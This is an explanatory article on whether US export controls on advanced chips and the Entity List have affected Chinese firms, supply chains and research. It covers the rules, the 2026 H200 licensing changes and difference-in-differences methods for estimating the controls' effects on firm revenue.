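# Do Export Controls on Chips and AI Work? Measuring Their Effects on Chinese Firms, Supply Chains and Research

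## What do the controls restrict, and what would it mean for them to work?

Export controls require sellers to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States used them through the Cold War to keep sensitive technology from its adversaries, relaxed many of them afterwards, and has since made them one of its main tools against China. From 2019 it restricted sales to a growing number of Chinese technology companies, of which the telecoms maker Huawei is the best known. In October 2022 it extended the restrictions to whole classes of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

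People who ask whether the controls have worked tend to mean different things. Some want to know whether restricted chips still reach China, others whether the controls have hurt Huawei, and others whether Chinese AI is worse than it would have been without them. Each question needs its own evidence, and the answers can differ.

### The rules in outline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls, which are of two basic kinds. End-user controls restrict sales to named organisations, while item controls restrict sales of a type of product, such as chips above a certain performance, to any buyer in the destination country.

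The main end-user control is the Entity List. According to BIS's guide *Entity List*, the agency first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert American goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to cover activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Under BIS regulations, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations to add. The regulations require "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has taken part in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so.

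Once BIS puts a firm on the list, making it a designated firm, exporters need a licence to sell to it, even for ordinary goods that any other company in China could buy freely. The rules allow an entry to cover only some products, but the economists Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) report in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that in practice entries cover everything subject to US export rules. They also report that the vast majority of Chinese entries carry a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. This is a little short of a ban, since BIS can still grant a licence.

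The list began with four firms. By January 2026 it had 3,313 entries from 88 countries, according to Albertson and colleagues, with 1,097 from China, slightly more than from Russia. Their total for China is 1,227 when they count every entry with an address there, and over 1,300 when they count additions since 2013. Before 2018, BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year. Since then it has added about 140 a year on average, with peaks of 204 in 2020, 183 in 2023 and 308 in 2024. The list still covers only a tiny part of Chinese business, given that the commercial database the economists used for company accounts holds 78 million Chinese firm records.

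Two narrower lists supplement the Entity List. The Military End User List, created in 2020, restricts specific items for military users. The Unverified List includes just over a hundred Chinese companies. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions when selling to these companies, and a company that refuses for 60 days to allow an inspection of how it uses American goods moves to the Entity List. The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" is easily confused with these lists, but it limits dealings with American defence contractors and does not restrict exports.

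The main item controls date from 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes them as covering advanced computing chips, computers that contain such chips, and chipmaking equipment. A university, a games studio and an army laboratory in Shanghai all face the same restriction. BIS tightened the rules a year later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes that since November 2023 sellers have also needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, even for data centres in other countries.

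Factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make most of the chips in question, so controls limited to goods made in America would miss most of them. Through the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims control over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. A Taiwanese factory that uses American tools may therefore need an American licence to ship its own chips to China. Some Entity List entries carry a footnote that applies the same idea to a particular firm. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule's reach again with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which dealt with both chips and chipmaking equipment.

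BIS both loosened and tightened the rules in 2026. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) removed the presumption of denial for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 AI chip and chips of similar or lower performance. Officials now judge each application separately. The seller must show, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait and that its shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to American users. Faster chips still face the presumption of denial. In November, BIS issued a rule requiring licences for some remote use of chips in foreign data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion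 Rule, a January 2025 plan to license chip exports worldwide in tiers. The Entity List stands as before, and an Affiliates Rule that would extend it to companies at least half owned by designated firms is on hold until 10 January 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

### Five outcomes that are easy to run together

Somebody who says that a control "works" could mean any of these:

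1. The restricted goods stop arriving.
2. The targeted firm shrinks, or pays more for what it needs.
3. The firm's technology falls behind.
4. The country's chip and AI capability falls behind.
5. National security improves.

They form a sort of ladder. The usual argument for controls climbs it from the bottom, and it can break at every rung.

In 2026, licence approvals were a misleading measure of how many AI chips reached China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that sellers had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, some of them for Alibaba and Tencent, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But the released entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show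 Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July the head of BIS had told Congress of only "minimal exports" of H200s so far, as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

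Sales figures and customs records are a better measure of how many chips reach China than licences are, though neither captures smuggled chips. They also don't show who blocked a shipment. In August, when the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China requires its own import licences for these chips and grants them case by case. Each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Attributing every missing chip to US controls would therefore have overstated their effect, because some were missing as a result of Chinese decisions.

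Even if controls stop the goods from arriving, the firm that wanted them may have a large stockpile, a Japanese supplier, or a domestic supplier that is nearly as good. Albertson and colleagues warn that the effects may come on gradually, as firms use up their stocks, lose suppliers and spend heavily to switch technology. A firm could therefore receive no deliveries in the first year and still have healthy sales.

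Company accounts are the natural evidence for the second outcome because they show revenue, staff, assets and costs, but they are easy to misread in both directions. A firm may keep its sales up while paying much more for its parts, in which case revenue alone does not show the damage. State loans or subsidies may also prop up a balance sheet that the control has hurt. When revenue does fall, the cause may be unclear. Albertson and colleagues find that designated firms do shrink, and they offer three possible reasons: the product gets worse without American parts, customers take the designation as a warning and buy elsewhere, or the firm cannot make enough to fill its orders. Only the first clearly involves a worse product, since a firm that loses wary customers may still be making exactly what it made before.

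To see whether a firm's technology has fallen behind, one would look at its products: how fast the chips are, how much power they draw, what share of those made actually work, and how many years after a foreign rival the firm reaches the same standard. Much of this is secret, so researchers often count patents and research spending, which firms report. Spending measures effort, and patents are only a rough guide to what the effort produced. Several of the studies that Albertson and colleagues review find that both go up after a designation. The control may have backfired, but a firm that has to reinvent a part it used to buy will also spend more on research and file more patents, and may still end up with a worse product than the one it had.

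Evidence from one firm's accounts is most misleading when it is used to judge the effect on a whole country. Take an invented chip company, Firm A, which sells 10 million chips a year in a country that produces 100 million. BIS designates it, and a year later it sells 5 million. Its rivals, none of them designated, have picked up its customers and some of its engineers, and together they sell 5 million more than before. A study of Firm A's accounts would correctly find that its sales fell by half, but the country still produces 100 million chips.

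A designated firm can also maintain its sales while the country as a whole is worse off. Firm A might do this by taking most of the country's limited advanced chipmaking capacity, so that a dozen smaller companies go without. Measuring the effect on the country therefore requires national data: total output by type of chip, the computing power that companies have installed, and how the country's best chips and AI models perform against the best elsewhere.

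Even if the controls set China back as a country, they may not have improved security. Armed forces may need far fewer chips than a country's internet companies do, and a government can supply its military first, in which case commercial AI would bear most of the shortage. Measuring the effect on security would require knowing which weapons or intelligence systems were delayed or worked less well because they lacked restricted technology, and governments mostly keep that secret. Any security gain would also have to be weighed against the losses if American chip companies lose revenue that would have paid for research, or if China builds an industry it would not otherwise have built. Of the five outcomes, security is the one officials cite most, but it has the least public data.

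### Compared with what?

Each of these outcomes needs a comparison before it can show an effect, and the obvious comparison, before against after, is usually the wrong one. The right one is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same firm or industry without the control. Write the effect as a subtraction:

effect of the control = what happened − what would have happened without it

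Suppose Firm A's sales fall from 10 million to 5 million after it becomes subject to export controls. If demand for its kind of chip was collapsing and it would have sold only 6 million anyway, the controls reduced its sales by 1 million. If demand was growing fast and it would have sold 15 million, they reduced its sales by 10 million. The firm's accounts are identical in both cases, so the fall in sales alone doesn't show how much effect the controls had. Estimating what a firm would have sold is harder because BIS does not pick firms at random. It picks them from strategic industries that are often already under political suspicion, and their sales may well have been on a different trend from the average Chinese company's before designation.

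"China is still advancing" fails as a test of the control for the same reason. Nearly every technology industry advances nearly every year. If the country in the example would have raised its output to 120 million chips without the control, then staying at 100 million means a loss of 20 million, and even a rise to 110 million means a loss of 10 million. Rising output shows that the control did not stop progress, but not whether it slowed progress, had no effect, or sped progress up by pushing the government to spend more. Measuring the gap with the United States doesn't help much either, since that gap also changes when American companies speed up or slow down.

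The H200 case shows that the counterfactual can be hard to define even for a simple measure like deliveries. Without any American rule, Chinese import licences would presumably still have kept some of the chips out. But Beijing might never have wanted to keep them out if Washington had not spent years showing that it could cut off the supply. The estimated effect of the controls therefore depends heavily on whether one holds Chinese policy fixed or lets it change, and I can think of no data set that settles which to do.

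### Which aim?

Even if we knew a control's exact effect, whether it succeeded would depend on its purpose, and officials have given more than one.

In 2023 the stated purpose was to deny military use by limiting Beijing's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips critical for military advantage", as summarized in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Morrison Foerster read the rules issued since October 2022 more broadly, as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, civilian as well as military, which amounts to slowing a rival. The January 2026 rule refers to maintaining American technological superiority, and BIS designed its conditions so that China's advanced computing would not exceed America's. The US can keep such a lead while still selling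 China many chips, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presented the H200 sales themselves as a way "to strengthen national security".

Suppose a Chinese internet company receives 100,000 H200s and uses them to run a shopping assistant. An official who wants to deny chips to the Chinese military can accept this if the army gets no access to the machines. One who wants to slow Chinese AI would consider it a clear failure. One who wants to keep a lead over China may call it a success if American customers received at least 200,000 H200s, as the January rule's cap on that product requires. Nvidia's halt in November reverses some of these verdicts.

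Some designations have little to do with technology. Albertson and colleagues note, for example, that in 2020 the committee added Chinese organisations for helping to reclaim land at disputed outposts in the South China Sea and militarise them. Washington may have wanted only to make a land-reclamation company lose business, or perhaps only to rebuke it publicly, and the state of China's chip industry is irrelevant to either aim.

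## How can the effect of a control be separated from everything else that happened?

No one can observe what a designated firm would have sold without the control, so economists estimate it from firms that BIS did not designate, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues call it "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design" in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026). A quasi-experimental design is a way to look for cause and effect when nobody ran an experiment.

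### The basic calculation

A hypothetical firm has sales of 100 million yuan when BIS designates it, and 90 million two years later. Over the same period, average sales in a comparison group of similar firms grow from 100 million to 140 million. If the designated firm would otherwise have grown at the same rate, its sales would also have reached 140 million. They are therefore 50 million yuan, or about 36%, below this counterfactual, although they fell by only 10%.

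The formula is a subtraction of two changes:

effect = (designated after − designated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

effect = (90 − 100) − (140 − 100) = −50

Subtracting the firm's own starting point removes whatever was always different about it, such as a better location. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes whatever happened to everybody, such as a recession. What remains is the effect of designation only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption, and Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, write it like this:

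E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

E means the average, Y(0) is what a firm would sell in period 1 or 2 without designation, and D is 1 for designated firms and 0 for the rest. The assumption can hold even if BIS picks unusually large firms, but not if it picks firms that were about to grow unusually fast or slowly. The calculation also assumes "no anticipation", meaning that designation has no effect before it happens.

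Nobody can test parallel trends directly, because the left side of the equation describes something that never happened. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. Roth and colleagues warn that this check often misses real differences, and that researchers who proceed only when it finds no difference introduce another bias. They also describe an alternative: assume that, without the designation, the groups would have drifted apart no more than they did before it, and report a range. If the groups had never drifted apart by more than 5 million yuan over two years, the firm's counterfactual would lie between 135 and 145 million, and its loss between 33% and 38%.

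### Turning log coefficients into percentages

Changes in yuan are a poor way to compare firms of very different sizes. In Albertson and colleagues' data, designated firms averaged about 700 million yuan in revenue before designation, against 142 million for undesignated firms in the same industries. If every firm grew by 40%, designated firms would gain an average of 280 million yuan and the others 57 million. Economists therefore usually use natural logarithms, which turn equal growth rates into equal changes.

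In logs, the effect on the invented firm is (ln 90 − ln 100) − (ln 140 − ln 100), or −0.44. It's tempting to read this as a loss of 44%, but it needs converting:

percentage change = 100 × (e^coefficient − 1)

That gives the 36% again. The conversion hardly matters for small coefficients, since −0.05 is a loss of 4.9%, but it matters a lot for large ones: −0.8 is a loss of 55%, and +0.5 is a gain of 65%. Crosignani, Han and colleagues explain how they convert their figures in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a New York Fed study of American firms that supply Chinese companies on BIS's lists. Albertson and colleagues give percentage losses from log regressions but do not say whether they converted the coefficients.

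Logs also fail for firms with no imports or no patents, since zero has no logarithm. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studies a 2007 US rule on exports to China, uses the inverse hyperbolic sine instead. This function behaves like a log for large numbers and equals zero at zero, but the results depend on the units. If a firm goes from no imports to $1 million, the transformed value rises by 14.5 when the data are in dollars and by 0.9 when they are in millions of dollars. Percentages from these regressions therefore call for more caution than those from plain logs.

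### When the control also affects the comparison firms

In the example, the comparison firms ended at 140 million. Suppose they got there only because they took the designated firm's orders, and would otherwise have reached 120 million. The designated firm would then have reached 120 million as well, and its true loss is 25%. The spillover has inflated the estimate to 36%, because the calculation counts the rivals' gain as part of the firm's loss:

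estimate = effect on designated firms − effect on comparison firms

estimate = (90 − 120) − (140 − 120) = −30 − 20 = −50

*Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) proves that the estimate generally equals the gap between the policy's effects on the two groups, as long as the groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. It doesn't show the size or even the direction of either effect. An estimate of zero could mean that a control did nothing, or that it hurt both groups equally. The error is even larger for the industry as a whole. If the industry consists of this firm and one rival, it has lost 10 million yuan of sales, a fifth of what the estimate suggests.

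Spillovers can also make the estimated loss too small. Crosignani and colleagues find that an American supplier becomes more likely to drop other Chinese customers after BIS restricts one of them. The supplier may fear that these customers will resell its goods to the restricted firm, or that BIS will restrict them next. If losing suppliers had cost each comparison firm 10 million yuan, each would have reached 150 million without the control, and the designated firm's true loss would be 40%.

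An estimate still sets a limit if the direction of the spillover is known. If rivals can only have gained, the designated firm lost at most 36%. Researchers can also look for comparison firms that the spillover doesn't reach. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) deals with policies whose effects spread only to nearby places. In the chip industry, the equivalent of nearby places would be firms selling the same product. A maker of phone cameras won't pick up orders for server chips, but its sales may follow quite different trends from a server-chip maker's, so there is a trade-off between finding similar firms and avoiding competitors.

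### Designations at different dates

BIS adds Chinese firms to the Entity List every year, so there is no single "before" and "after". Researchers long dealt with this by running a two-way fixed-effects regression:

sales of firm i in year t = αᵢ + λₜ + β × Dᵢₜ + error

Here α is a constant for each firm, λ is a constant for each year, D switches from 0 to 1 when BIS designates the firm, and β is the estimated effect. If all designations happen on the same date, this is ordinary difference-in-differences. If the dates differ, the regression also uses firms designated early as comparisons for those designated later, even though the early ones are still affected by their own designation. Roth and colleagues call these "forbidden" comparisons.

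Here are two invented firms that would each have sold 100 every year without designation:

| Firm | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, designated in 2019 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Late, designated in 2020 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Designation left Early's sales 10 lower in 2019 and 30 lower in 2020 than they would otherwise have been, and Late's 10 lower in 2020, an average loss of about 17. But from 2019 to 2020 Early's sales fell by 20 and Late's by only 10, so compared with Early, Late seems to have gained 10 from its designation. The regression on these six numbers gives a β of exactly zero because it puts a weight of 1 on Early's 2019 loss, 0.5 on Late's loss and −0.5 on Early's 2020 loss. The negative weight makes the largest loss count as a gain. If Early's sales had dropped to 60 in 2020, β would be +5, and designation would seem to have increased sales.

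Including undesignated firms reduces the problem. With one that stays at 100, β becomes −10. As the number of such firms grows, β approaches −15, which is still somewhat short of the true average.

Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid forbidden comparisons altogether in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). They group firms by the year g in which treatment began, which here means designation, and estimate a separate effect for each group in each later year t:

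ATT(g, t) = average change from year g − 1 to year t among firms designated in year g − average change over the same years among firms not yet designated by year t

ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated". With an undesignated firm in the table, the method recovers the true losses of 10, 30 and 10. The researcher can then average them by the number of years since designation to see whether the damage builds up. The survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) explains that each average covers only the groups observed that many years after designation. If the data stop in 2024, the five-year figure describes only firms designated by 2019.

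Albertson and colleagues use this estimator and give more weight to undesignated firms that resemble the designated ones. An undesignated firm whose characteristics imply a probability p of designation gets a weight of p/(1 − p), so a firm with a 50% chance counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. This works only if similar undesignated firms exist, so it can't be used to study the large makers of a product once BIS has designated all of them.

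Crosignani and colleagues use a stacked regression, which also avoids the forbidden comparisons. For each round of export controls, they build a separate data set of newly affected firms and firms that are unaffected or not yet affected, running from three years before the round to three years after. They then stack the data sets and run one regression, with separate constants for each firm and for each combination of industry, size and year within each round.

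The older regression is less misleading in practice than the table might suggest. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. The sign changed in 14.9% of comparisons with a Callaway–Sant'Anna type of estimator, but only 3.9% had both a sign change and a significant difference between the two estimates. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, ran the same test on 355 results from business journals, and the sign changed in 25.1% of comparisons. The disagreements were concentrated in data that firms or other units enter and leave, and in studies where every unit eventually receives the treatment.

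Databases of Chinese firms have the first of these problems but usually not the second, because BIS has never designated the great majority of Chinese companies. Relying on the older regression weakens an export-control study, but that isn't by itself a good reason to reject its findings. Crosignani and colleagues ran both versions and got similar results.

### Matching and permutation when there are few firms

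Albertson and colleagues have enough data on only 149 designated firms. When these firms are split by industry, the groups are too small for the usual measures of statistical uncertainty, which require large samples. The economists therefore also match each designated firm with undesignated firms in its industry that had similar revenue, assets and profit before the designation. They measure similarity by the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each difference by how much firms typically vary and accounts for characteristics that tend to rise together, such as revenue and assets.

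For each designated firm, they draw one match at random, favoring closer firms, so a candidate at distance 1 is three times as likely to be drawn as one at distance 3. They calculate the effect, repeat the process with many new sets of matches, and average the results. One weakness is that they match on size and profit but not on past growth, even though the parallel trends assumption is about growth. Liu and colleagues, who also use matching to check their main results, include the growth rates of sales, capital, employment and research spending.

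The spread of results across draws shows how much the answer depends on the choice of comparison firms. It is not a confidence interval, as Albertson and colleagues acknowledge. If a designated firm's factory had burned down in the same year, nearly every match would show a large drop in its sales, but their close agreement would not show whether designation caused the drop.

A permutation test deals with chance more directly. The researcher pretends that BIS had designated different firms and recalculates the effect for each alternative. There are 15,504 ways to pick 5 firms out of 20. If 310 of them produce a drop as large as the real one, chance alone would produce such a drop about 2% of the time. Albertson and colleagues call their small-sample method permutation-based, but the procedure they describe reshuffles the comparison firms and keeps the designated firms fixed, so it doesn't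 yield this probability. The simple permutation test also assumes that all 20 firms were equally likely to be designated, which is hard to believe when officials choose them on security grounds.

### What else was happening to designated firms

Because BIS does not pick firms at random, the estimate can be too low or too high. If the invented firm would have reached 180 million yuan without the control, rather than 140 million, the control's true effect was a 50% loss, and the estimate of 36% is too low. If it was already losing customers and would have reached only 110 million, the true effect was an 18% loss, and the estimate is too high. Matching firms on their published accounts doesn't reveal which case applies, because the accounts don't show military contracts or foreign suspicion.

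Subsidies also make a control's effect harder to isolate. If Beijing compensates a firm because it was designated, the money is a consequence of the control, and an estimate that includes it correctly shows how the firm fared overall, but not how much damage it would have suffered without help. If Beijing would have subsidised that industry's strategic firms anyway, the money is not an effect of the control and hides some of the harm. Albertson and colleagues point to research on Russian companies under Western sanctions, some of which gained revenue and capital as the state gave them subsidies, contracts and loans. Some of that support came at the expense of other Russian borrowers, so the comparison firms suffered as well.

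Stockpiling breaks the no-anticipation assumption. Suppose a firm normally imports 100 chips a year, buys 130 when it hears that a control is coming, and buys 60 the year after. Its imports fall by 54% between those two years, but its total for both years is only 5% below normal. Stockpiling may have slightly affected the estimate by Liu and colleagues. BIS disclosed a draft of its 2007 rule in July 2006, and the affected firms' imports rose slightly before the rule took effect. Liu and colleagues argue that this rise works against their finding of a sharp fall. That is right if imports would have kept rising, but if firms were buying early, some of the fall only offsets those early purchases.

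The largest waves of designations also coincided with the tariffs that the United States and China imposed on each other's goods in 2018 and 2019, and with the start of the pandemic in 2020. These events distort the comparison only if they affected the two groups differently, for example because designated firms depended more on exports or had factories in cities with longer lockdowns. Crosignani and colleagues reduce this problem among American firms by comparing only exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. They also note that the tariffs did not single out companies, and that the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking, came near the end of their data.

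The effect of the October 2022 item controls on Chinese chip firms is harder to isolate, because these controls restrict undesignated firms too. Comparing designated with undesignated chip firms therefore shows only what designation adds to the item controls, which may be little even if the two together do great damage.

The worst-hit firms may also disappear from the data. Suppose BIS designates ten firms of equal size. Four collapse and stop reporting, and the other six lose 10% of their sales. The average loss is 46%, but a researcher who sees only the survivors will find 10%. Albertson and colleagues require at least three years of accounts after designation, which they concede tilts their sample towards survivors. They can't tell how many of the missing firms failed, because a firm may also stop reporting when it no longer wants credit from abroad. They also can't see whether a designated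 firm has moved business to a new sister company, in which case some of the sales it appears to have lost were only transferred.

### Where the data come from

Orbis, a commercial database owned by Moody's, has the widest coverage of Chinese company accounts, including those of private firms. It draws on credit-rating files and public records, and it over-represents large, internationally connected companies. That suits the study of designated firms fairly well, but Albertson and colleagues found financial data for only 660 of the 1,227 Chinese entries, and most of those 660 had too few years of accounts to use.

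Databases of Chinese listed companies, such as CSMAR and Wind, draw on the annual reports of firms that trade in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The reports give research spending and government subsidies in some detail, so researchers can examine both directly. The databases leave out Huawei, which has never sold shares to the public. They also leave out universities and research institutes, which is a large omission because 235 of the 732 Chinese organisations that Crosignani and colleagues counted on BIS's three lists were universities or other institutions.

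Crosignani and colleagues use FactSet Revere, a database that gathers links between suppliers and customers from company filings, websites, press releases and news reports, and records when each relationship began and ended. They could connect only 92 of the Chinese organisations to American suppliers. The data omit relationships that neither side disclosed, and counting links treats a trial order the same as a billion-dollar contract.

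Customs records are better for following the goods themselves. The Chinese records that Liu and colleagues use give the value, quantity, product code, country and firm for every import transaction, but they cover only 2000 to 2016, before Huawei's designation. Customs records also miss smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. American export rules and customs offices classify products differently, so a customs category for a "controlled" product usually includes some goods that anyone may buy. Liu and colleagues give this as one reason recorded American sales of controlled products to China did not fall to zero after 2007.

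Patents are the most complete of these records, since China's patent office keeps every application filed there. But companies often keep a valuable manufacturing process secret rather than patent it, and a simple count gives trivial and important applications equal weight. The office also normally waits 18 months before publishing an application for an invention, so counts for the most recent years are always incomplete.

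Most studies need to combine several of these sources, and they lose firms each time they do. Liu and colleagues had to link customs records to China's survey of larger manufacturers by company name. They matched 182,293 firms, 23% of those in the survey and 29% of those in the customs data.

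## Does being put on the Entity List shrink a Chinese firm?

Being put on the Entity List probably shrinks the typical mid-sized Chinese firm by a lot. The main evidence is a study by Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They estimate that over the five years after designation, firms' revenue averaged 44% to 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, depending on how one reads their figures. Research on larger firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen finds little or no loss of sales, so the result may not apply to the companies Washington worries about most.

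### From 1,227 entries to 149 firms

The economists started with the 1,227 Entity List entries that have an address in China. The list gives names in English letters and no Chinese tax numbers, so they looked up each organisation's Chinese name and registration code and used these to search Orbis. They found some financial data for 660 entries, but only 149 had the required five or six years of accounts (the paper gives both numbers), including at least three years after designation.

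The study covers 12% of the entries. Its coverage of designated companies is higher, because many entries are universities and research institutes. If these make up about a third of the total, as they did in the New York Fed's count, the study covers roughly 18% of the companies.

The accounts cover 2012 to 2024. The study leaves out the 491 Chinese organisations that BIS added to the list in 2023 and 2024, because none could have three years of accounts after being added.

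The sample also seems to leave out the largest firms. The average firm in it had 637 employees before designation, while Huawei has more than 200,000. The standard deviation of revenue, a measure of how widely firms differ, was 534 million yuan across 763 yearly observations. A single observation of 50 billion yuan would have raised it above 1.7 billion. Either the largest firms had no usable accounts or the economists cut off extreme values.

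### What happened to the accounts

Of the ten items that Albertson and colleagues examined, seven fell significantly and none rose.

| Item | Fall as reported | Fall if the figure is a log coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Intangible assets | 61% | 46% |
| Revenue | 58% | 44% |
| Cash | 51% | 40% |
| Cost of goods sold | 44% | 36% |
| Current liabilities | 42% | 34% |
| Total assets | 36% | 30% |
| Employees | 33% | 28% |
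| Revenue, year one | 35% | 30% |
| Revenue, year five | 82% | 56% |
| Employees, year one | 17% | 16% |
| Employees, year five | 64% | 47% |

The first seven rows are averages over five years. The right-hand column is probably correct, because the economists mention no conversion from logs and tell readers to treat the estimates as ordinary regression coefficients. The choice of column matters most in year five, when a designated firm would have either less than a fifth or almost half of its expected revenue.

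Both columns show shortfalls relative to how the firms would have done without designation, although the paper's conclusion describes them as losing about half of their pre-designation revenue. If the comparison firms were growing, the designated firms' revenue fell by less than that.

Firms seem to have used up what they could most easily spare. Cash fell for three years and then recovered slightly. Intangible assets, which include patents, software licences and goodwill, fell sharply and recovered somewhat in years four and five. The value of factories and machinery did not change significantly, and staff numbers fell by less than sales. Albertson and colleagues think managers behave this way when they expect trouble to pass, spending cash before they sell machines or dismiss workers.

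Two measures of financial safety did not change significantly: the solvency ratio (the owners' share of a firm's assets) and the current ratio (short-term assets relative to debts due within a year). The economists conclude that designation makes firms smaller but doesn't usually put them out of business. The claim about survival is weak, as they partly concede, because a firm that closed within three years could not enter the sample.

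The finding on profit is harder to believe. Profit before tax did not change significantly, and profit per yuan of sales rose, even though costs fell by a smaller percentage than revenue. If a firm with revenue of 100 and costs of 90 saw revenue fall by 44% and costs by 36%, it would have revenue of 56 and costs of about 58, so its profit of 10 would become a small loss. Part of the explanation may be that a loss has no logarithm, so loss-making years dropped out of the log regression unless the economists treated them separately. The averages also seem to cover different firms. Before designation, average costs were 810 million yuan and average revenue was 700 million, yet average profit was positive, which suggests that some firms reported one item and not the other.

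The revenue loss rises from 30% in year one to 56% in year five, but the two figures describe different groups, since only firms designated before 2020 have five years of later accounts. The average can therefore rise even if no firm's loss grows. For example, if firms designated in 2019 lost a steady 56% from the start and an equal number designated in 2021 lost a steady 4%, the average would be 30% in year one and 56% in year five. Following the same firms through all five years would show how much of the increase reflects growing losses.

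To compare industries, the economists used their matching method and followed firms for only three years, because too few remained after that. Revenue fell in every industry, and fastest in electronics and computers. Computer firms cut staff within a year, roughly in line with sales. Electronics firms kept more workers per yuan of sales. Their costs rose, which is consistent with paying more to replace American parts, while costs in other industries fell.

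Neither electronics nor computer firms had significant changes in total assets, intangible assets or current liabilities, so other industries account for the falls in the overall averages. Albertson and colleagues suggest that state support or easier access to Chinese finance may protect the most strategic firms. But the groups are small, and these differences are much less certain than the overall fall in revenue.

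### Why would losing suppliers cut sales?

The Entity List restricts what a firm can buy but doesn't forbid anyone to buy the firm's products. Albertson and colleagues offer three explanations for the fall in sales, each of which would leave different evidence: a worse product, wary customers and unfilled orders.

If a camera maker has to replace its American image processor with a slower one, its losses should begin when its stock of processors runs out and shrink as the substitutes improve.

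Customers who see the listing as a warning are likely to leave quickly, even if the listed firm buys nothing from America. A foreign phone operator might worry that its supplier will be unable to make repairs three years from now, or that Washington will punish the supplier's customers next.

A firm with too few parts to fill its orders should have a growing backlog, along with idle workers and machines.

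A 30% shortfall in the first year seems fast for firms that still have stockpiles to use, which is some evidence for the warning explanation. The rise in staff per yuan of sales fits idle production lines, but it would also happen if customers had left. The economists say they can't tell the explanations apart. Separate figures for sales at home and abroad would help distinguish them, since foreign customers have more reason to be nervous.

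Designation may even attract customers inside China. *Sanction Busting or Industry Boosting*, a preliminary study by the Harvard political scientist Jialu Li, covers 270 Chinese firms designated by April 2022 and 4,655 of their competitors. In the two years after a designation, the designated firms and their competitors each won about 14 more government contracts. They also signed more contracts with other companies. Li argues that businesses took the government's orders as a sign that it would support these firms.

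### How far off could the estimate be?

Leaving out failed firms makes the estimated loss too small. But some firms that stopped reporting may be doing well with Chinese loans, and leaving them out would make the estimate too large.

The estimate also exaggerates the loss if the comparison firms picked up the lost orders, because their own sales then rose. A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain most of the estimated loss. The 149 designated firms had combined revenue of about 104 billion yuan a year before designation, so a 44% loss is about 46 billion. The 2,131 firms in the matched comparison group had about 1,230 billion. If they took every lost order, their sales would have risen by less than 4%, and the true loss would be 42%. Designated firms outside the sample presumably lost orders too, but even if that made the comparison firms' gain five times as large, the true loss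 would still be about a third. The exaggeration could be worse if the orders went mainly to the few firms most like the designated ones, because those firms count for most in the comparison.

Evidence on whether rivals gain is mixed. Li finds the rise in government contracts only among competitors, and a Chinese-language study, *The Impact of the US Entity List Sanctions*, finds that productivity rose among publicly traded firms in industries where some firms were put on the list. *The influence of the U.S. export controls against China on the resilience*, by He, Chen and colleagues (2025), finds that firms in such industries became slightly less resilient. Its index of resilience combines three years of sales growth with the stability of a firm's share price. The index averages 0.762 and falls by 0.0044, or 0.6%, once an industry is affected. By the second year after that, the difference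 is no longer significant.

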